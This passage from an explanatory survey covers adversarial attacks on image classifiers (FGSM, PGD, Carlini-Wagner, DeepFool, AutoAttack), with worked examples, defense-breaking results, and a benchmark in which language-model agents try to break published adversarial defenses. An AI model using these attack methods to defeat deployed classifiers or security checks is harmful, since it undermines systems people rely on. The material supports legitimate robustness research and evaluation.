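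Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing a constantly updated pool of adversarial examples into training. This cut a small network's error on clean MNIST digits to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. The result did not show whether the network had become harder to attack, and Shalizi suspected that the training might only move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

### Fooling images

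Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for the opposite error, in which a network confidently assigns a familiar class to an image that shows nothing a person would recognize. These "fooling images" don't have to stay close to an original picture, so there is no perturbation budget.

An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites produced the images. It stores the best image found so far for each class. At every step it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored one. An image evolved for one class can therefore become the starting point for another. The algorithm uses only the network's scores and needs no gradients.

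Nguyen and colleagues stored images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts as random noise and mutates independently, so the results look like television static. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color. Its units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians, which create repetition and symmetry, and evolution changes the units and their connections. Visitors to a website had already used CPPNs to breed recognizable pictures, and the researchers had hoped theirs would be recognizable too.

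On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images above 99%. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% for the same kind of network on the real photographs it classified correctly.

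Many CPPN images contained a detail typical of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Some repeated the detail many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks learn local features more than the overall structure of an object. Several networks shared some of these features. Although AlexNet and GoogLeNet have different designs, AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet.

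Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. For MNIST, they did this repeatedly, evolving new images against each retrained network. Fooling images made up a quarter of the fifteenth network's training set, but newly evolved images still fooled it with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round of retraining reduced the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. That round needed about seven times as many fooling images as there were photographs in an ordinary class. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet network also labeled 45 of 70 recognizable CPPN pictures from the website as fooling images, so it had at least partly learned to detect the CPPN style. Fooling images made by another method could still work against such a network.

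### Confidence far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, including the vast areas that contain no training images. An input deep inside one class's region can therefore receive high confidence without resembling any member of the class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018).

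1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions. Inside each, the logits are linear functions of the input plus constants, Z = Vx + a.
2. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some α onward the point stays in one of them.
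3. There, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. If the rows differ, one class almost always has the largest vₖ·x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

With two classes, equal constants and a logit lead that grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, the confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Dividing all logits by a fixed number is a common way to correct overconfidence, but a larger α still produces the same confidence.

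The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested images by scaling up the pixel values of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then moving the values back into the valid range. Across four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

In networks built on the same radial basis function as the RBF SVMs, by contrast, confidence approaches an even split between the classes far from all known examples. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that searches around noise images for the most confident prediction and lowers that confidence. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of overconfident predictions in the clipped-noise test from 99.9% to 3.4% without raising the ordinary error rate. On a dataset of house numbers, the share was still 50.2%. The theorem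 also holds for the retrained networks, but with a larger α.

### What people see in these images

Shalizi's notes had suggested using Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, for an experiment on how adversarial examples look to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people there for the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In the first, participants saw 48 of the CPPN fooling images and guessed which of two labels a machine had given each one. They picked the machine's label over a random alternative 74% of the time (chance would be 50%). In another, participants chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them beat chance.

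Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and found much weaker agreement than the 88% suggests. With 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches to count as beating chance. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of images, against 2% for guessing. In a new experiment, participants chose among four labels that all fitted an image's visible features. For a glowing orange curve that a network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell from 49.8% when the alternatives were random to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement on newly generated static images was at chance.

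The researchers deliberately chose hard competing labels, so 28.5% is a low estimate of what people can do. Even so, the two studies are fairly consistent. People notice some of the features behind the classifier's answer, but these are rarely enough for them to pick out its label from a thousand classes. Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* it. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, whereas a classifier has to choose a label either way. They also doubted that people could guess the classifier's label when the perturbation is made up of tiny changes across the whole image.

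Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, measured the gap in the opposite direction by reversing the usual constraint. The attack starts with a correctly classified image and makes the perturbation *at least* a given size, while following the gradient to keep the original label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network classified every image correctly, with nearly 100% confidence, up to an L2 distance of 16. That is a distortion of about 0.29, roughly 45 times the average in the ostrich pictures. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 8% at that distance, where participants chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

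The 8% comes from only 12 judgments, but at a distance of 12 the figure was 9% from 23 judgments, so the drop is hard to doubt. People did equally badly on random noise of the same size, so the size of the change is enough to explain their failure. The attack's role is to keep the network's answer fixed while the object becomes unrecognizable to people. A second network, which Borji used as a stand-in for human viewers, still recognized 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, far more than the five people did, so it was a poor substitute at that distance. Even a network adversarially trained to 45% robust accuracy against ordinary small perturbations still kept its original label on all of the heavily altered images.

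## How do gradient attacks work within a fixed perturbation budget?

The L-BFGS attack solves a series of optimization problems for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a formula that needs only one gradient. They derived it from their view that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

A perturbation δ changes a linear score w·x with n inputs by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If an L∞ budget limits the change in each input to ε, the attacker can maximize each term separately, raising input i by ε where wᵢ is positive and lowering it by ε where wᵢ is negative. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w). It raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight.

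A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 input values. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the aligned perturbation raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. If the score is the difference between two classes' logits, a shift of 5.9 toward one class turns odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the other into odds of more than 3 to 1 against it.

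This calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs, n, grows. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the effect of the aligned perturbation grows only with √n. Whatever the size of the weights, the aligned perturbation has about √n times the effect of random noise, or 388 times in this example.

For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as linear near the original image, so that L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient with respect to the input. The same argument then gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

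x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A targeted version computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it. The four-pixel classifier from the first section had a score gradient of (3, 0, −4, 0). With ε = 0.03, the sign rule adds (0.03, 0, −0.03, 0), which raises the score by 0.03 × 7 = 0.21, from −0.2 to +0.01, and flips the label.

For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. One such model told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. After an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, its error rate rose to 99%, though people can still read digits altered this much.

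The best-known FGSM example is a picture of a panda. The ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. The budget was 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest change in pixel value that an ordinary image file can store. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked whole test sets. Two of their models were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

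| Model | Dataset | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Preprocessing had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so the 0.1 is not comparable with budgets on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

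### Where the linear explanation falls short

One gradient step is often enough to cause a misclassification, but making that step larger can add little. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites FGSM error rates on ImageNet of 63% to 69% for every budget between 2/255 and 32/255, so a budget 16 times larger added at most six percentage points. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, a larger ε would keep pushing the error up towards 100%. At the larger budget, the gradient measured at the original image no longer reliably gives a direction that increases the loss.

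*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and the researchers counted how many pieces a straight line crosses as it leaves an image. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity around an image but not approximate linearity, because a line can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly the same, and the loss would still rise most of the way.

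### Projected gradient descent

An attacker can handle a changing gradient by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) and called it the basic iterative method. At each step, they changed every pixel value by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, then clipped the result to stay within ε of the original. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which comes to 10 steps for ε = 8. They chose this rule so that the image could reach the edge of the budget without too much computation.

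Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimization under constraints. Its update is:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns a point outside the budget to the nearest permitted point. The full attack runs as follows:

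1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move each value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and then to the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and keep the image with the highest loss.

Clipping each value separately is the correct projection for L∞. For an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation. For example, δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) has length 0.05, so to fit a budget of 0.04, the attacker multiplies it by 0.8 to get (0.024, 0, −0.032, 0). The L2 version also steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, because the sign rule gives the best step only under L∞.

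A made-up example with two pixels shows what the extra steps achieve. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels in units of 1/255, with a budget of 4 units, and suppose the loss changes by 2a + b − ab. The gradient is (2 − b, 1 − a). At the original image this is (2, 1), so FGSM moves to (4, 4), where the loss is 4 *lower* than before. PGD with a step size of 1, starting from the original image, takes this path:

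| Step | Position (a, b) | Gradient there | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (2, −2) | 6 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (3, −3) | 11 |
| 5 | (4, −2), clipped from (5, −2) | (4, −3) | 14 |
| 7 | (4, −4) | (6, −3) | 20 |

The attack reverses direction in b when the gradient changes sign, and ends at the highest loss in the permitted square. A run that starts at (−3, 3) goes to (−4, 4) instead and stays there, with a gain of only 12. Testers use several random starts because a single run can get stuck this way.

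The step size has to suit the number of steps. If the steps are too small, the attack never reaches the edge of the budget, and if they are too large, it jumps back and forth over the best point. A common test on CIFAR-10 uses ε = 8/255 with 20 steps of 2/255. These steps add up to five times the budget, which leaves the attack room to change direction.

### Is PGD close to the best gradient attack?

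The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima within the budget, and PGD might stop at a poor one. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The runs had reached different maxima, about as far apart as one would expect two random points in the permitted region to be.

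They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods would rarely find. The evidence is also limited, because restarting one algorithm many times does not show what a different algorithm would find.

Later tests of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model give some support to the conjecture. They used adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. They measured the model's robust accuracy at 46% under their strongest white-box attack, and years of work on better attacks have lowered that only to 44.04%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Models trained against FGSM alone fared worse. Goodfellow and colleagues had used such training to cut a maxout network's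 FGSM error from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues point to later work in which slightly stronger attacks still produced high losses on such models.

### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient is informative. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Changing a value from 0.52 to 0.53 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD's steps leave the image unchanged. Robust accuracy then appears to equal ordinary accuracy. But changing a value from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so rounding can enlarge a well-chosen perturbation.

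Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common this problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all supposedly secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The attacks repaired the gradient in ways that matched its cause:

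- **Steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding.** The attacker runs the real defense to get the output, but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. For rounding, it is enough to pretend that the step returns its input unchanged. The technique is known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- **Randomness.** If the defense randomly crops or rescales each image, the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
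- **Gradients that vanish or explode.** Some defenses run a long optimization loop on each input, and the gradient shrinks or grows at every pass. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

They also listed warning signs that a tester can check for without knowing the cause: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or a larger budget leaves the success rate unchanged.

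### AutoAttack

Even with a reliable gradient, researchers testing their own defenses had to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice made the defense look better. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed these choices with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. They tested more than 50 defended models, and robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points (summarized in Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*).

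Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising often enough. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

The first version uses the cross-entropy loss, which has a weakness. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but it can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The second version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simplest, untargeted form, this is:

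DLR = −(Z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third largest)

For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 with the first class correct, the DLR is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. It stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by 100. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and targets several wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores and needs no gradients, so it can expose a defense that merely hides them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Fixed settings also let readers compare results from different papers.

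However, no fixed test can measure every defense accurately. One RobustBench entry added a neural differential equation to an existing robust model. AutoAttack measured the new model's robust accuracy at 71.28%, almost five points above the original model's 66.56% under the best-known attack. When testers also tried adversarial examples made for the original model, the new model's accuracy fell to 64.20%, about two points below the original's. Talluri also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and work showing that defenses that clean images with a diffusion model fail once the attacker computes their gradients correctly. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack as its standard test but invites attacks adapted to particular defenses.

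### How robust are the best models, and what does it cost?

The table gives the highest robust accuracy on each of four RobustBench tracks. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared robust models with ordinary ones. The column covers the 90 models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average loss of clean accuracy, in points |
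|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% (2024) | 93.68% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% (2024) | 95.51% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% (2023) | 75.22% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% (2024) | 78.80% | 8.5 |

The L2 and ImageNet records are probably a little too high. Both are AutoAttack results for MeanSparse, a method that filters small variations out of a network's internal signals. On the main CIFAR-10 track, an attack using BPDA reduced MeanSparse's score from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, its score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench.

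The leaderboard does not include every strong result, and when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet against L∞ attacks, again under AutoAttack, by training a model with a billion parameters on a billion images. The main CIFAR-10 record has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' model, but an attacker can still make the best listed model fail on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images with changes of at most 8/255.

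Bunzel found larger accuracy losses when comparing all 186 robust models with the best ordinary model for each dataset: 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 7.7 under L2, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. These figures overstate the accuracy lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models often have newer designs or more training data. The same-architecture figures are fairer but may understate the loss, because many of the ordinary baselines come from the original papers, while some of the robust models had extra data and newer training methods.

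### Can language models break defenses?

Attacking a new defense takes expert work, because the attacker must work out how it disrupts the gradient. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do this on their own. They collected 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions. The attack succeeded if the defense's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

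The agents worked through four stages: running the defense, making it differentiable, attacking with FGSM and attacking with PGD. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defenses running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 of these and PGD on 11, for an overall success rate of about 21%. Of the 40 failures, 29 came before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

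Other failures involved gradient masking. In one case, the agent got around a non-differentiable step by writing a gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. This gradient was nonzero but useless as a direction for an attack. Giving the models a published paper showing how to break the defense did not significantly improve their results.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version, published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and 79% of the simplified ones, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Talluri's April 2026 review still relied on the preprint's lower scores. Coding agents have improved a lot since mid-2025, so 37% is probably well below what current models could achieve, especially because many of the early failures came from handling old software.

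## How small can an adversarial perturbation be made?

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests whether a model fails within ε of an image, but doesn't measure the distance to the nearest failure. To find that distance, an attacker minimizes the size of the perturbation instead. For a linear classifier, this minimum can be calculated exactly, and several attacks on deep networks repeat that calculation many times.

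### Exact distances for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier multiplies two inputs by the weights 3 and 4, and its score for the current input is 5. The attacker has to lower the score by 5 to reach the decision boundary, and the cheapest way to do so depends on the norm:

- Under L2, the attacker moves directly against the weights. Each unit of distance lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the smallest perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1.
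- Under L∞, the attacker lowers both inputs by the same amount. Lowering both by 1 takes 7 off the score, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71.
- Under L1, the attacker changes only the second input, because it has the larger weight. The distance is 5/4, or 1.25.

The general formula divides the score by a norm of the weights:

distance = |score| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p = 2, q is also 2. For p = ∞, q is 1, and for p = 1, q is ∞.

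The valid pixel range can change the size of the smallest perturbation. If the second input can fall by only 1 before it reaches zero, the L1 attacker takes 4 points off the score there and removes the last point by changing the first input by 1/3, for a total distance of 1 + 1/3.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this calculation to neural networks. Their attack treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the boundary of that linear version, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. For a score f that separates two classes, each step is:

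−f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

With the weights and score above, this gives (−0.6, −0.8) again. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so the attack enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

With more classes, each rival class k has its own boundary with the current class y. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one and moves towards the nearest:

|Zₖ − Z_y| / ‖∇Zₖ − ∇Z_y‖₂

Suppose one class's logit is 2 below the predicted class's and the difference between their gradients has length 1, while another class's logit is 4 below and the gradient difference has length 4. Dividing each logit gap by the corresponding length gives boundary distances of 2 and 1, so DeepFool moves the input toward the second class, even though it is less likely. For other norms, DeepFool divides by the matching q-norm of the gradient difference.

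The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's own L2 length.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | not tested | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | not tested | 4.7% |

The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is designed for L∞. The comparison also used a single ε per dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so easy images received as large a perturbation as hard ones. Even under L∞, DeepFool's perturbations were between a third and a little over half the size of FGSM's. They were about as small as those from the L-BFGS attack, and DeepFool was much faster, usually needing fewer than three steps. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image,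 while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool may miss the smallest perturbation.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner looked for closer adversarial examples and accepted a much higher computing cost. Their L2 attack minimizes:

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(largest other logit − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Here t is the target class. With logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the third class as the target, f is 1.9. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once the target's logit matches the highest of the others, and from then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation. With κ = 5, the attack continues until the target's logit is 5 above the highest of the others, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident wrong answer.

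The choice of f affects both how often the attack succeeds and how large the perturbation is. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on MNIST. With random target classes, the logit margin above and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, but cross-entropy needed perturbations about 25% larger. The same margin computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44% of images. The gradient of a probability is tiny near a confidently classified image and grows enormously on the way to the target, so a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

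To keep pixel values valid, the attack replaces them with a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image. Clipping is simpler, but a pixel pushed beyond its limit can have a zero gradient, and the search then cannot bring it back.

The constant c balances distance against misclassification. If it is too small, the image barely moves. If it is too large, the search takes the steepest route to the target and ignores the distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but less efficiently. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their tests of the different losses, they tried 20 values per image with 10,000 optimization steps for each. (In the L-BFGS attack, c multiplies the distance instead, so the search there runs in the opposite direction.)

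L0 and L∞ need different methods. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by its gradient, and fixes the lowest-contributing pixel at its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. For L∞, plain gradient descent keeps switching between pixels because the norm penalizes only the largest change. The attack instead penalizes every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% each time it succeeds.

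All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image tested. With the easiest target class, the L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85 for DeepFool. The paper describes its attacks as never worse than earlier ones, although iterative gradient sign needed a slightly smaller change in one L∞ test, 0.0078 against 0.0092. It also says changing the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired ImageNet label. The averages support this only for the easiest target, which needed a change of 0.004, or one step on the 256-step scale. Random targets needed about 1.5 steps and the hardest about 2.5.

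### How defensive distillation failed

The attack became famous for breaking defensive distillation, a defense by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that had seemed to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, and records the probabilities it gives to each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T, and runs it at temperature 1 when classifying new images.

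In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped FGSM. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke the defense on MNIST by modifying an existing attack. The main change was to shrink the logits before the softmax. The modified attack reached 96.4% targeted success while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks then succeeded on every image. The table gives average perturbations for random targets at T = 100.

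| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances on CIFAR-10 by about 80%, but the perturbations were still very small. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost nothing, which understates this change.

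Defensive distillation had worked by gradient masking. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, and they stay that large when the temperature is set to 1. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 200, 100 and 10, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids the same problem. The logit margin does not use the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish. On MNIST, temperatures from 1 to 100 had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance the L2 attack needed. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

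They also broke the defense without using its gradients, by attacking an ordinary network with a higher κ and giving the resulting examples to the distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of these examples fooled it.

### Faster searches

The search for c makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images. Their attack, DDN, does not use c. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. If the image fools the network, the next length is 5% shorter, and otherwise it is 5% longer.

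On ImageNet, 100 iterations of DDN took under 10 minutes for 1,000 images and found adversarial examples for 99.6% of them, at an average L2 distance of 0.38. The Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours and averaged 0.47. On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner found slightly smaller perturbations, averaging 1.40 against DDN's 1.46, but it used 540 times as many gradients.

FAB returns to DeepFool's geometry. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that DeepFool has no incentive to stay near the original image. FAB corrects this as follows:

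1. Approximate the nearest decision boundary by a flat plane, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the closest valid point on that plane to the current image, and the closest to the original image. The method respects pixel limits exactly, as in the L1 example above.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, overshooting slightly.
4. If the label has changed, go 10% of the way back to the original and continue.

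FAB calculates each boundary distance by dividing a logit gap by a gradient length, so multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change the distance. One defended CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy, for an L∞ budget of 8/255. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced this to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without either change. PGD was slightly stronger than FAB, however, on a reduced version of ImageNet under L2 and L∞.

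*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended DDN's idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. Its attack, FMN, uses the linear distance formula to choose its first budget, then tightens the budget after each success and loosens it after each failure. Unlike DDN, which also stretches smaller perturbations to meet the budget, FMN only shortens those that exceed it. Stretching sparse perturbations hampers the search for better directions.

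### Which attack finds the smallest perturbations?

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it outperforms earlier ones, but the comparisons do not always agree. In tests from 2016, DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were five times as large as those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Rony and colleagues used the same network design and found a gap of only 16%.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and compared the area under each attack's curve with the area under the best curve, built from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and the best curve reaches zero at a budget of 1. An attack that never succeeds leaves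 an area of 0.90 up to that budget. If the best curve leaves 0.30 and an attack leaves 0.36, the attack achieves 0.54 of the possible 0.60 reduction in area, so its score is 90%.

DDN ranked first under L2 on ImageNet and tied for first with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10. A targeted version of Auto-PGD ranked first under L∞, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack did not reach the top five under any norm, but it was designed for tens of thousands of passes, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well it performs with unlimited time.

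The software mattered as much as the algorithm. The original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% under L1 on CIFAR-10, while the version in one popular library scored about 26%. The library version restarts five times by default, so it ran out of passes before it could try small budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, because the two use different losses by default. A weak result for a named attack may therefore reflect its settings.

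### Changing only a few pixels

Under L0, the attacker must choose which pixels to change and how to change them. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which allows about 3 × 10²³ different sets of ten. Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of changed pixels, because shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.01 leaves that number the same. Choosing pixels is easy for a linear classifier, because each pixel has a fixed maximum effect and the attacker can start with the pixels that have the largest. It is harder for a deep network, where the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

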